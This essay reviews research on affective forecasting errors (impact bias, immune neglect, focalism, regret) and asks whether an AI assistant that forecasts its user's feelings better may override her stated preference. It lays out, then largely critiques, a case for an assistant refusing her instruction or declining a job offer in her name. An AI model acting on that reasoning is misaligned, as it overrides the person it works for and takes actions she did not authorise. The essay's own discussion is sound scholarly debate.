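# Affective forecasting errors as grounds for AI overriding people's stated preferences

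## What is the argument for letting an AI override a stated preference?

An affective forecast is a prediction of how someone will feel in the future. People rely on forecasts of their own feelings when they choose a job, a home or a spouse, but psychologists have found that these forecasts are often wrong. AI assistants have begun to act for their users as well as answer them, by sending letters, booking flights and accepting offers. If an assistant could forecast its user's feelings better than she can, might it be justified in giving less weight to what she asks for, or even acting against it?

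Suppose a firm in a distant city offers a woman a better-paid job, and she tells her AI assistant to accept. The assistant has several years of her messages and calendar entries, and records of people who made similar moves. It predicts that in a year she will rate her life at about 6 out of 10 if she goes and about 7 if she stays. She expects to be happier if she goes. She is a mentally competent adult, the offer is genuine, and nobody else depends on her decision. The only thing that could be wrong with her request is that she has mispredicted how she will feel.

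### The terms

Her instruction to accept the job is a stated preference, meaning something a person says she wants or asks an assistant to do. An assistant discounts a stated preference when it gives the preference less weight because it thinks the person has probably mispredicted how she will feel. The assistant overrides the preference when it acts against it, or refuses to act on it, for her own sake.

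Economists have often measured how well off people are by what they choose, and by that measure the woman cannot choose wrongly. Saying that she can requires more than one notion of utility. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes three. Decision utility is the weight an option carries in a person's choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels moment by moment. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the experience to have been. The woman picks the new job, so it has the higher decision utility for her, but her days there could still feel worse than her days at home. The assistant's 6 and 7 are forecasts of life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how well her life is going, which can differ from all three.

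Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for her own good and without her agreement. Philosophers and lawyers often add that the interference must go against her will, and *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?* (2007) separates a narrow reading of that phrase from a broad one. On the narrow reading, the interference need only thwart her current preference. On the broad reading, it must thwart all the desires she would avow if asked. An assistant that declines to send her acceptance plainly goes against her will in the narrow sense. In the broad sense it may not, because she would presumably also avow a desire to be happy, and the assistant is serving that desire. The broad reading is too lenient, because nearly everyone would avow a wish to be happy, and so hardly any interference in the name of happiness would count as paternalism.

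A more useful distinction is between means and ends. In *The Storrs Lectures*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) describes a means paternalist as someone who steers people towards what they already want, for instance by encouraging a buyer who wants to save money to choose a refrigerator that is cheap to run. An ends paternalist interferes with the goals themselves. Sunstein favours means paternalism, and in a later essay, *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he takes the satellite navigator as his model because it helps drivers get where they want to go and they can ignore it. The test he and the economist Richard Thaler propose is whether people end up better off "as judged by themselves".

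It is harder to say which sort of paternalist the assistant would be, because that depends on why the woman wants the job. If she thinks it will make her happier, an assistant that talks her out of it, or refuses to accept it for her, is correcting her means. If she wants to find out how good she is at the work, doing the same replaces her end with one the assistant prefers. The words "accept the offer" fit both cases. Sunstein concedes that the distinction between means and ends is problematic, and that it can be hard to identify a person's ends over time.

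### The five premises

The argument for letting the assistant override her goes like this.

1. People choose largely by predicting how the options will make them feel.
2. Their predictions err, and err in ways that change what they choose.
3. The assistant predicts the person's feelings better than the person does.
4. The feelings she will later have are what her choice should serve.
5. Whoever predicts those feelings better may act on the prediction, even against her request.

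So where the assistant's forecast conflicts with the request, the assistant may override it.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims that could hold for some people and choices but not others. Premise 2 requires more than it seems to. Suppose the woman expects to be at 9 in the new city and 8 at home, but would actually be at 7 and 6. Both predictions are two points too high, a large error on such a scale, yet she has still chosen correctly. A misprediction matters to the argument only if it reverses the order of the options, or if an accurate prediction would have led her to look for a third.

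Premise 3 requires only that the assistant forecast her feelings better than she does, not that it forecast them well. But "better" might mean better on average across a million users, and an assistant that meets that standard could still forecast worse than this woman on this occasion. She may know, for example, that she is about to leave her partner, which her calendar might not show.

Premise 4 is a claim about what is good for a person or what she has reason to aim at, so no amount of data on feelings could establish it. Its role in the argument also depends on whether premise 1 is kept. If she really is choosing by predicted feelings, the assistant can say that it holds her to her own standard. A defender could give that up and insist that later feelings are what count whether or not she was choosing by them, but that is a bolder argument and amounts to ends paternalism.

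The argument also raises a question of authority. A surgeon may know far better than a patient how the patient will feel a year after an operation, and may be right that the patient will be glad of it, but still may not operate without consent. Premises 1 to 4 show at most that the woman would do well to listen to her assistant. Premise 5 has to turn that into a permission for the assistant to act, and people who find the argument persuasive tend to read that permission into the word "better", I suspect without noticing.

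### Mill's objection

The argument conflicts with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Making him happier is not sufficient justification. Mill's reasons are partly about knowledge. He thought that each person has the greatest interest in his own well-being, and that even an ordinary person has ways of knowing his own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" those available to anyone else. Outsiders who interfere must rely on general presumptions, which may be false. Even when the presumptions are true, Mill thought, outsiders are as likely as not to misapply them.

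If premises 2 and 3 are true, Mill's claim is wrong, at least about future feelings, because the woman does not know those better than everyone else does. His claim is safest about the present. She knows better than anyone that she is restless at her desk today. She is less well placed to know how she will feel on a wet Sunday in a city where she knows nobody, since neither she nor the assistant has experienced it.

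Mill's point about general presumptions is harder to answer. A forecast built from the records of other people who moved is a general presumption, however closely the assistant matches them to her. Using years of her own messages might bring the forecast closer to knowledge of her in particular, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Mill also has a reply that does not depend on who knows more. He grants that people will make mistakes against advice and warning, but holds that letting others constrain them for their own good is a far greater evil. This denies premise 5, and making the assistant more accurate would not refute it. Mill was content for others to offer advice, and even to press it on someone who had not asked, so long as that person remained the final judge.

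Scholars disagree about how much of this still holds given the research on human error. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) describes three camps: coercive paternalists, who think the findings undermine Mill's principle and support mandates and bans; libertarian paternalists, who use them to argue for warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment; and antipaternalists, who resist such inferences.

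### The argument in law

Legal scholars made a version of this argument well before anyone could apply it to an AI assistant. In *Law and the Emotions*, Jeremy Blumenthal (2005) reviewed research on how people mispredict their feelings and discussed its implications for American law, including jury compensation awards, surrogacy contracts, and patients' advance directives about their future care. He ended by speculating about paternalistic policy. In *Emotional Paternalism*, Blumenthal (2007) treated emotion as a reason to reconsider paternalism, noting that people mispredict their feelings about events that matter to them, and sometimes even the feelings they will have minutes later.

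In his 2012 article *Expert Paternalism*, Blumenthal defends expert decision-makers and summarizes his replies to the standard objections. Critics say that people must be free to err because they learn from their errors. Blumenthal answers that they often fail to learn, most obviously when a decision comes only once. Critics also say that people value choosing for themselves, and he answers that people often put decisions off or hand them to others. The first answer has some force in the woman's case, since few people move to a distant city often enough to get good at it. The second has very little, because she has made this decision herself and handed over only the errand.

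Blumenthal asks whether an expert who would decide for others can decide better than they can, and whether the expert will act in their interest. He thinks that experts, though also biased, usually decide better than laypeople, and that critics exaggerate the danger of experts serving themselves. Both questions also apply to the assistant. The research he reviewed found that people mispredict other people's feelings as well as their own, which weakens the case for human experts on this matter. An AI system would need separate evidence that it predicts feelings better. The assistant is also run by a company, and if that company earned a fee from employers for each hire, it would have its own reason to want the woman to move.

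Blumenthal still calls himself an "anti-anti-paternalist" rather than a paternalist, and accepts that intervention may be the wrong policy in most circumstances. He wants to lower the barrier to weighing its costs and benefits, which is a much weaker position than premise 5.

Sunstein also stops short of it, for different reasons. His 2013 lectures list affective forecasting errors among the ways people go wrong, but not among the four groups of mistakes he treats as market failures. He thinks a serious failure of that kind gives a government a presumptive reason to respond. The response should depend on costs and benefits, and because people differ and officials err, it should usually be mild, such as disclosure, a warning or a default rule. He does not rule out mandates. An assistant that forecasts for one user at a time could still err, but it might avoid part of the problem of differences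 between people, which is some of the appeal of the AI "choice engines" that Sunstein has since discussed.

### The request and the satisfaction behind it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. That phrase is ambiguous in the woman's case, because she wants the assistant to accept the offer and also wants the satisfaction she expects the job to bring. If her forecast is right, accepting the offer gets her both, and the assistant's designer doesn't have to choose between them. If it is wrong, the assistant can carry out her request or pursue her satisfaction, but not both.

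A designer might have the assistant treat her request as an instruction, in which case it accepts the job, or as evidence of what would satisfy her. If the request is evidence, other evidence can outweigh it, and the better the assistant's model of her becomes, the less her request adds to it. A developer who trained assistants on how content their users were a year later, with no separate reward for doing as they asked, would be pushing them toward treating requests as evidence, even if no one at the company had thought about paternalism.

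Strict literalism is also unattractive. If she had misread the salary in the offer letter, she would want the assistant to point that out before it accepted. A defender of the argument can say that a mispredicted feeling is also a mistake of fact and deserves the same treatment. This has some merit, but she can confirm that she misread the salary by rereading the letter, and she has no similar way to check a prediction about how she will feel next year. If she goes, she will find out how she feels in the new city but not how she would have felt at home, so even afterwards she will not be able to check the comparison the assistant relied on.

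### What the assistant could do about it

"Override" covers only the strongest of the assistant's possible responses. From mildest to strongest, the assistant could inform the woman, ask her a question, delay, set a default, refuse, or do something other than what she requested. These are ranked by how much she must do to get what she asked for.

An assistant that informs her gives its forecast and reasons, and accepts the job as instructed. One that asks first puts a question to her, such as what she hopes the move will bring, and accepts once she answers. One that delays holds the acceptance until tomorrow and checks whether she still wants it sent. One that sets a default arranges what happens if she does nothing. It might draft a letter asking the firm to let her work from home, and send it that evening unless she tells it to accept outright. One that refuses does not send the acceptance,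 though she can still write to the firm herself. One that acts otherwise turns the job down in her name, and the firm may have hired someone else by the time she finds out.

An assistant overrides her stated preference if it refuses to act on it or does something else instead. Milder responses can also become overrides. A day's delay amounts to a refusal if the offer expires tonight, though it would be harmless if the offer stood for a week. A default she never notices may do more to determine where she lives than an open refusal, which she could get around in five minutes. The ranking from mild to severe therefore holds only if the assistant tells her what it is doing.

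How much of the argument the assistant needs also depends on how it responds. It can justify telling her its forecast if it has noticed something she may have missed, even if it doesn't predict better than she does. Mill would not have objected to that. Asking a question or imposing a short delay needs a little more justification, because it takes up her time and presumes some chance that she will change her mind. The assistant can justify turning the job down on her behalf only if all five premises hold for this woman and this job.

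## How do people mispredict their feelings?

People usually predict how an event will make them feel by simulating it in their minds and taking their reaction as a guide to how the event itself will feel (Gilbert and Wilson, 2009, *Why the brain talks to itself*). A woman with a job offer, for example, pictures herself in the new office, notices her mood lift, and concludes that she would be happy there. She will be wrong if the picture leaves out something that matters, or if her mood lifted for another reason, such as the dull afternoon she is having at her present desk.

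Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, the psychologists behind much of this research, conclude in a review (2005) that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, and go wrong mainly about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. People are less reliable about things they have never tried, like riding a roller coaster. But patients awaiting a kidney transplant were right that it would help them. According to *Affective forecasting*, a review for the Happier Lives Institute (Coleman, 2022), they expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher out of 100 a year later, and afterwards put the improvement at 15.

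People are much better at predicting whether an experience will be good or bad than at predicting how much better one option will be than another. Knowing good from bad is enough to choose between a holiday and a root canal, but it doesn't help the woman much. The assistant forecasts that she would rate her life at 6 or 7 out of 10, and both are good, so her choice depends on the size of the difference.

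### Impact bias

Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) looked for it in three real settings. They called it "durability bias" because they were mostly interested in how long feelings last.

In the first study, 571 psychology students at the University of Texas rated how happy they were in general. Those who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness ratings of 36 students whose relationships had ended in the past two months. Students without a partner also predicted how happy they would be six months into a new relationship.

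For the tenure study, the researchers wrote to assistant professors at the same university, who would later be considered for a permanent post, and to people who had won or lost such a decision there in the previous ten years. The assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after each outcome. In the election study, a researcher asked 57 people who had just voted for governor of Texas in 1994 how happy they would be a month after their candidate won or lost. George W. Bush beat Ann Richards, and when the researcher telephoned the voters a month later, she reached 25 of them.

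The table gives the average predictions and ratings from Gilbert and colleagues, all on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

| Event | Predicted happiness | Actual happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure denied, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Own candidate lost, one month on | 4.07 | 5.33 |
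| Own candidate won, one month on | 4.90 | 4.40 |

After each of the bad events, people were more than a point happier than the forecasters had expected. The students who had recently broken up were about as happy as those who never had. Errors about good events were smaller and less consistent. When the researchers pooled the three studies, the effect size was about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

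The tenure study is probably the most famous of the three, but only seven of its respondents had been refused tenure in the previous five years. With so few, it could easily have missed a real difference between them and the colleagues who succeeded. The assistant professors expected too slow a recovery, but they were right about the longer run. For the sixth to tenth years after a refusal they predicted 4.97, and people who had been refused that long ago averaged 5.23.

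The professors may have been right about which outcome was better. They expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in happiness over the first five years, and the observed difference was about 0.5 points in the same direction. A professor who gave up her weekends to win tenure might have sacrificed too much for it, even if she was right to want it.

In the break-up and tenure studies, the people who predicted their feelings were not the people who lived through the event, and the two groups may have differed. Students who had never had a break-up may have been more likely to take one badly, and some of those who had broken up had presumably ended the relationship themselves. The election study avoids this problem, since the same voters predicted their feelings and later reported them, and none of them could decide the result. But it is very small, with either 10 or 15 Richards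 supporters (the paper's text and table give different numbers).

### Immune neglect

People who suffer a setback tend to find ways to feel better about it. After being turned down for a job, for example, they find fault with the employer, notice advantages in the job they have, or decide that they never much wanted to leave. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system. Immune neglect is the failure to foresee how much these habits will help. Since people don't try to get over good news, immune neglect would explain why they overestimated their misery more than their joy.

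The Richards supporters seem to have done something like this. Before the election they rated Bush's prospects as a governor at 2.93 out of 7, and they expected to think the same of him if he won. A month after his victory they rated him at 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so they could not have been responding to anything he did as governor.

This evidence is only suggestive, since losing may be a bigger event than winning. To isolate the mechanism, the researchers needed two equally bad events, one easier to explain away than the other. They invited 91 women students to apply for a $25 job trying out products. Each applicant read her answers to a list of questions into a microphone, supposedly for business students listening next door. Half believed that a single student would decide alone, using questions that had little to do with the job. The others believed that three students would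 hear answers to relevant questions and would reject an applicant only if all three independently found her unfit. Every applicant then received a rejection letter.

Some of the women had predicted how they would feel ten minutes after a rejection. On a ten-point scale, those facing the single judge expected their happiness to fall 1.90 points from its level on arrival, and those facing the panel expected it to fall 2.00 points. Ten minutes after the rejection, the happiness of the women rejected by the panel had fallen 1.26 points, while those who had the single judge to blame were as happy as when they arrived. Every applicant knew how the decision would be made before she predicted her feelings, yet the two groups made almost the same predictions despite the large difference in how they later felt.

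Only 39 of the women in the analysis had made predictions, and the overall statistical test for the pattern did not reach significance, although the specific comparisons the researchers had planned came out as they expected. Immune neglect cannot explain the whole error. Just after reading the letter, before they had much time to make excuses, both groups were already well over a point less unhappy than they had predicted.

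Another of the experiments used an invented newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when a playpen collapsed. Students who read only a summary expected the full story to upset them equally whether or not the adults were at fault, but students who read the whole story were less upset when the adults were to blame. In that version, however, the baby also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live. This might have changed readers' reactions too, so the job experiment is better evidence.

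People readily notice their friends rationalizing but don't notice themselves doing it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that this is because rationalizing works only while a person does not see herself doing it. If they are right, an assistant could make its own forecast wrong by announcing it. Suppose it tells a woman that she will get over losing her job within a month, because she will persuade herself that the firm was badly run. She may then find it harder to persuade herself. The researchers did not test this, but it is a reason to doubt that a forecast of someone's feelings stays accurate after she hears it.

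They also suggest that gloomy forecasts can be useful. A student who believes that failing tomorrow's test would ruin her life will probably skip the party and study. Her forecast is badly wrong, but correcting it might lead her to study less and fail the test.

### Focalism

Immune neglect explains only overestimates of misery, but people sometimes overestimate joy too. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) proposed a cause that applies to both. Focalism is predicting one's feelings from a single event or feature and neglecting everything else that will be going on in one's life. A football fan who imagines a victory doesn't think about Monday's lecture or the laundry, though he knows both are coming.

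If focalism causes the error, reminding people of the rest of their lives should reduce it. To test this, the researchers recruited 27 football fans at the University of Virginia about two months before a game against North Carolina. All predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win and after a loss. The researchers first had some of them fill in a "diary" for the Monday after the game, presenting it as a separate study. These fans estimated how many hours they would spend on ten ordinary activities, such as classes, meals and seeing friends, then wrote down what they expected to be doing in each hour of the day.

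Virginia won. Fans who had not done the diary exercise had predicted that on the day after a win they would be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale, but they were 0.14 points below it. Those who had done the exercise had predicted a rise of only 0.08 points and were 0.54 points below. The exercise therefore cut the average overestimate from about 1.6 points to about 0.6.

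With 27 people, that reduction could be partly luck, and the direct test of whether the diary shrank the error was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). There is stronger evidence that the diary makes predictions more moderate, because the researchers also found this effect among 88 fans before a different game. In another of their studies, 263 fans rated their happiness over several weeks of the season. By the Monday or Tuesday after a game, fans whose team had won were no happier than fans whose team had lost. When the researchers asked some of them what they had been thinking about that day, only 3 of 283 answers mentioned the game.

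The diary might have worked by reminding people that other events would distract them from the game, or that those events would bring feelings that offset their feelings about it. To separate these explanations, Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine a fatal accident in space and predict their happiness afterwards. A diary of only bland activities, such as cooking, moderated the predictions about as much as one that mixed pleasant and unpleasant activities. This favours the distraction explanation, since cooking produces little feeling that could offset grief. Psychologists still dispute how much of the error in such studies comes from question wording, though Wilson and colleagues argue that wording cannot explain all of it.

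The diary matters for premise 3, the claim that the assistant predicts the woman's feelings better than she does. The exercise only got the students to use what they already knew, that they would be going to class on Monday. An assistant could do the same for the woman by asking her to write out an ordinary Tuesday in the new city, hour by hour. Her forecast might improve in a few minutes, which would reduce the assistant's advantage. Showing that the assistant beats her first guess therefore doesn't show that it predicts her feelings better than she could.

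### Comparing places to live

Focalism takes a slightly different form when people compare options, because they attend to whatever differs between them. In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked whether people are happier in California than in the American Midwest. As Coleman reports, residents of the two regions rated their satisfaction with life almost identically, at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet people in both regions predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians did like their weather better, but weather is a small part of anyone's life, and people think about it a lot mainly when someone asks them about California.

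The study compared people who already lived in the two regions and did not follow anyone who moved, so it cannot rule out that some Midwesterners would be happier somewhere sunnier. For the woman, it is better evidence about how she reasons than about how she would fare. When she compares her present home with a distant city, she thinks of the salary and the new office because those would change. She can easily overlook her health, her temperament and much of her working day, which might be the same in either place.

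Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) found a similar error among students about to be randomly assigned to university dormitories. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable building than in an undesirable one, but later, students in both kinds of building were about equally happy. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the California comparison, because students did not end up in the good buildings by being richer or more cheerful.

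The students mispredicted because they focused on the buildings' physical features, which differed much more than their social life did. Yet when the researchers asked them directly, they said that social life mattered more to their happiness. Coleman calls this an "isolation effect", in which people attend to the features that vary most between the options, even if other features matter more. The students failed to apply their own view of what makes them happy, so an assistant that pointed this out would be holding them to their own standard, much as Sunstein's means paternalist does.

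The student study shows a misprediction but not a bad choice, because the students did not choose their buildings. Home buyers do choose, and the purchase is one of the largest of their lives. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, used survey data to compare buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with the satisfaction they later reported. Moving into their own home was associated with higher life satisfaction, as the buyers expected, but they overestimated how much of the gain would last. The professors who wanted tenure had also predicted the direction of the change correctly but misjudged its size.

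### Projection bias

Projection bias is the habit of assuming that a present state, such as hunger, pain or calm, will persist. People who have just eaten a large meal find it hard to imagine wanting the next one, and researchers have found that supermarket shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want food later.

The shoppers know from repeated experience that hunger returns. They mispredict their future feelings because they are full when they make the prediction, and their present state biases it. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this error, which suggests that the woman could make it even if she had moved house several times before.

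Projection bias also complicates Mill's claim that people know their own feelings best, even for present feelings, where the claim is safest. The woman knows that she is restless today, but if she decides today, that restlessness may mislead her about next year. She could check by asking herself again after a good week. If she still wants to go, her wish is less likely to come from a bad mood.

Except for projection bias, the errors described so far are all overestimates. People could correct many of them without an AI system by expecting to feel closer to normal than they predict. Projection bias can produce errors in either direction. The shopper who has just eaten underestimates her later appetite, so telling her to expect a weaker feeling would make her forecast worse. To correct for projection bias, an assistant would have to know what state she was in when she made her prediction and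 what state she will be in later.

### Regret

Regret differs from the feelings discussed so far because it is about a choice. A person who regrets something compares what happened with what might have happened, and usually blames herself for the difference. People often make choices to avoid regret. They may keep shares they would like to sell, or accept a job they are unsure about, because they imagine blaming themselves later.

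Four studies suggest that people overestimate how much they will blame themselves. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) compared near misses with clear failures, because most people expect a near miss to hurt more. Students who took part in a contest in one study expected to feel more regret if they nearly won than if they clearly lost. But the losers felt "equally little regret" in the two cases, according to Innovations Report's press release on the research, *Regrets, we've really had a few*.

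The other three studies took place on the subway. Riders predicted how much regret and self-blame they would feel if they missed a train narrowly or by a wide margin, and the researchers compared these predictions with the feelings of people who had missed one. Again, people overestimated how much worse the narrow miss would feel. The researchers attribute this error to people being better at avoiding self-blame than they realize. For example, a rider expects to blame herself for not walking faster, but after missing the train she blames a slow ticket machine. This is immune neglect applied to one's own decisions, and the researchers conclude that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance" that they do not need.

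Missing a train is a minor loss, though, and the next one comes soon. The paper quotes Rick's warning to Ilsa in *Casablanca* that if she doesn't board the plane she will regret it, "Maybe not today. Maybe not tomorrow", but for the rest of her life. A study on a subway platform can't show whether he was right. Regret about a marriage or a career may grow over the years, or return whenever something recalls the choice.

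People do not always overestimate regret. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports two studies with different results. In one, people who had made fairly high offers in a negotiation and then unexpectedly failed to get a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. In the other, students who received better marks than they expected overestimated how much they would rejoice but slightly underestimated their regret, though this underestimate was only marginally significant and may not be real.

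Still, an accurate forecaster would often predict less regret than the person does. Suppose the woman tells her assistant to accept the job because she would never forgive herself for turning it down. The assistant could reasonably reply that she would probably forgive herself sooner than she expects. If fear of regret is her main reason for going, that reason is weaker than she thinks.

The same finding also limits the assistant's case against the move. If she goes and is disappointed, she will probably excuse that choice as well. She may decide that the firm misled her, or that she had to find out what the work was like. To refuse her request because she would regret moving, the assistant would therefore have to forecast a lot of regret. The more accurate its forecasts were, the less often it could honestly do so.

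## How large are the errors, and do they lead to wrong choices?

The argument for overriding the woman holds only if people mispredict their feelings in ways that change what they choose. Most of the research measures only the gap between the feeling people predict and the feeling they later report. Psychologists disagree about how wide that gap is, and its width is weak evidence of whether people choose badly.

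### The size of the overestimate

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The studies used different rating scales, so the paper converted each result to Hedges's g. This is the difference between the average prediction and the average later rating, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's ratings vary. If people predict 7 on average and later report 6, and the standard deviation is 2 points, g is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

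Across all the studies, g was 0.55, a medium-sized overestimate. It varied with whether researchers asked people how they felt in general or how they felt about the event itself, and with whether they asked right after the event or later. The table gives the average g for each combination.

| Later question | Asked at once | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
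| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 estimate differed reliably from zero. The 0.37 estimate comes from very few studies, and its margin of error runs from just below zero to 0.78, so it is compatible with no overestimate or a large one.

Levine and colleagues think the usual research procedure produces part of the 0.80. In a typical study, a student imagines that her candidate has won an election, and a researcher asks how happy she will be in general a few days later. Because she has just pictured the victory, she may think the question is about how she will feel when she thinks of it. After the election, the researcher asks how happy she is these days, without mentioning the result, and she answers about her life as a whole. Both answers could be accurate, yet the researcher would record an error. This differs from focalism, in which she understands that the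 question is about her whole life but wrongly expects the election to dominate it.

The researchers tested this idea during the 2008 presidential election with 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain. Before the vote, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording barely changed their predictions. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 for the general question and 7.50 for the specific one, and McCain's supporters averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

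The measured errors depended heavily on the wording of the later question. When the researchers asked how happy students were in general, McCain's supporters were much happier than they had predicted (g = 1.44), and Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted (g = 0.48). When the researchers asked how happy students were about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier.

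To test whether people misread the question, Levine and colleagues had 99 other students answer the general version about a future election and then say how they had interpreted it. Three quarters said they had predicted how they would feel when the result came to mind. These students had predicted more happiness than the rest (7.74 versus 7.04).

Clearer questions reduced the error in a study of exam grades. The researchers asked some students how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood before asking how they would feel in general. Among students whose grades were lower than they had expected, the added questions cut the overestimate of the grade's effect on general mood by two thirds. The remaining third suggests that people exaggerate the effect of bad news on their general mood even when they understand what the researcher is asking.

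The studies of break-ups, tenure and the Texas election all used the general question after a delay, so misreading may account for some of the gaps between predicted and actual feelings. Misreading cannot explain why applicants in the job-rejection experiment failed to foresee that rejection by a panel would hurt more than rejection by a single judge, because it would have inflated both groups' predictions in the same way.

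### Wilson and Gilbert's reply

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), accusing Levine and colleagues of leaving out many studies that contradicted their claim, classifying studies badly, miscoding some, and averaging together conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. For example, the football diary reduced fans' overestimates, so averaging fans who kept it with fans who didn't would understate how wrong people are without that help.

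Wilson and Gilbert also recalculated two of the averages, both for questions about the event. When the questions were asked after a delay, they got 0.53 instead of 0.37. When the questions were asked at once, they got 0.50 instead of −0.01. Leaving out the most disputed studies lowered the 0.50 to 0.35. If Wilson and Gilbert are right, people overestimate even their immediate reactions.

Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively, rather than stating criteria and applying them to every study. For example, Wilson and Gilbert had counted a spring-break holiday as a good event when students predicted pleasant feelings and as a bad event when they predicted unpleasant ones. Levine and colleagues also said they had never claimed that the bias does not exist. They had hypothesized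 that the general question, asked after a delay, produces larger errors than the others, and they found that this held even when they excluded the studies designed to reduce the bias.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. Wilson and Gilbert argued that people who read a distressing story two minutes ago are obviously still thinking about it. Levine and colleagues tested this with a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who rated their feelings immediately after reading it averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the predictions. Those who answered questions about how well written it was before rating their feelings averaged 3.41, and those who watched a neutral two-minute video first averaged 2.93.

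This supports the decision to treat two minutes as a delay. It also partly supports Wilson and Gilbert, because a feeling that weakens so much in two minutes makes up very little of how someone feels over the following week. Someone could predict her first reaction accurately and still be badly wrong about how she would feel that week.

The pooled figures for questions about the event cannot settle the dispute, because each is based on about seven studies and changes a good deal if a few of them are coded differently. The election experiment is better evidence that it matters how the question is worded, because the researchers varied the wording while keeping the event the same. Wilson and Gilbert think the result could have other explanations, but neither side denies that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood.

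### Intensity, frequency and mood

Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, separately measured three things that earlier work had combined as "impact": the intensity of people's emotion about an event, how often they felt it, and the event's effect on their mood. They studied 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. Both groups predicted intensity better than frequency or mood, and their overestimate of the effect on mood grew over time. Lench and Levine had also worked on the disputed 2012 paper, so this study is not an independent check on it.

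A person could correctly predict how intense a feeling will be and still be wrong about how much it will affect her average mood. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman expects thinking about her new job to raise her mood by 3 points, and expects to think about it half the time. She therefore expects an average lift of 1.5 points. If she is right about the 3 points but thinks about the job only a tenth of the time, the average lift is 0.3 points, and she has overestimated the effect of her pride on her average mood fivefold.

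Which of these predictions matters depends on what she is choosing. Levine and colleagues point out that people pay for concerts and holidays largely for how they will feel during them and when they remember them, so accurate predictions of intensity should help them choose well. A job in another city also affects the many hours when she won't be thinking about having taken it, so errors about frequency and mood matter more for that choice.

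An AI assistant could easily repeat the mistake Levine and colleagues describe. Suppose it asks a woman, just after discussing her job offer, how happy she will be in a year if she accepts. She says 9, meaning how she will feel about the job. The assistant compares this with its own forecast of 6 for her satisfaction with life as a whole, and concludes that she is 3 points too optimistic. Part of that difference may come from how she interpreted the question. The assistant would have to ask about the job and her life as a whole separately before treating her answer as an error.

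### Level and order

Psychologists distinguish absolute accuracy, which means predicting the right level of a feeling, from relative accuracy, which means predicting how feelings will rank. Suppose a person usually rates her positive feelings at 50 out of 100, predicts 80 for tomorrow, and then feels 60. Her prediction is 20 points too high, but she is right that tomorrow will be better than usual.

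The psychologists Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling (2012) reanalysed the raw data from earlier studies to compare the two. Their sample, as Therapy Toronto gives it, was 1,074 participants in 16 studies, all of whom had both predicted and later reported their own feelings about the same event. People did better on relative accuracy than on absolute accuracy, and Gosling concluded that they are "not as hopeless" as the literature suggests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*

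Relative accuracy was still modest, with an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, then when two participants make different predictions, the one who predicted the stronger feeling later reports the stronger feeling about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation also compares different people's reactions to the same event, such as a defeat, and those who expect to take it hardest do tend to take it somewhat harder. But a choice depends on how one person's options compare, which the correlation doesn't measure. The woman could be right that she would enjoy the new city more than her brother would, but wrong that she would enjoy it more than staying at home.

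Following the same people over many days comes closer to what she needs, because each person's good days can be compared with their own bad ones. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) followed 209 people for a week. Every evening, participants looked back on the day and predicted, on scales from 0 to 100, how strongly they would feel emotions such as excitement and anxiety the next day. They also reported their current feelings up to nine times a day.

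On average, participants predicted 2 to 3 points more positive feeling for the next day than they then reported. Their forecasts of negative feeling were about 6 points higher than their reports during the day, but matched what they recalled in the evening. Errors about negative feeling were larger for forecasts of a whole week, at 8 points compared with participants' recollections and 16 points compared with their reports at the time.

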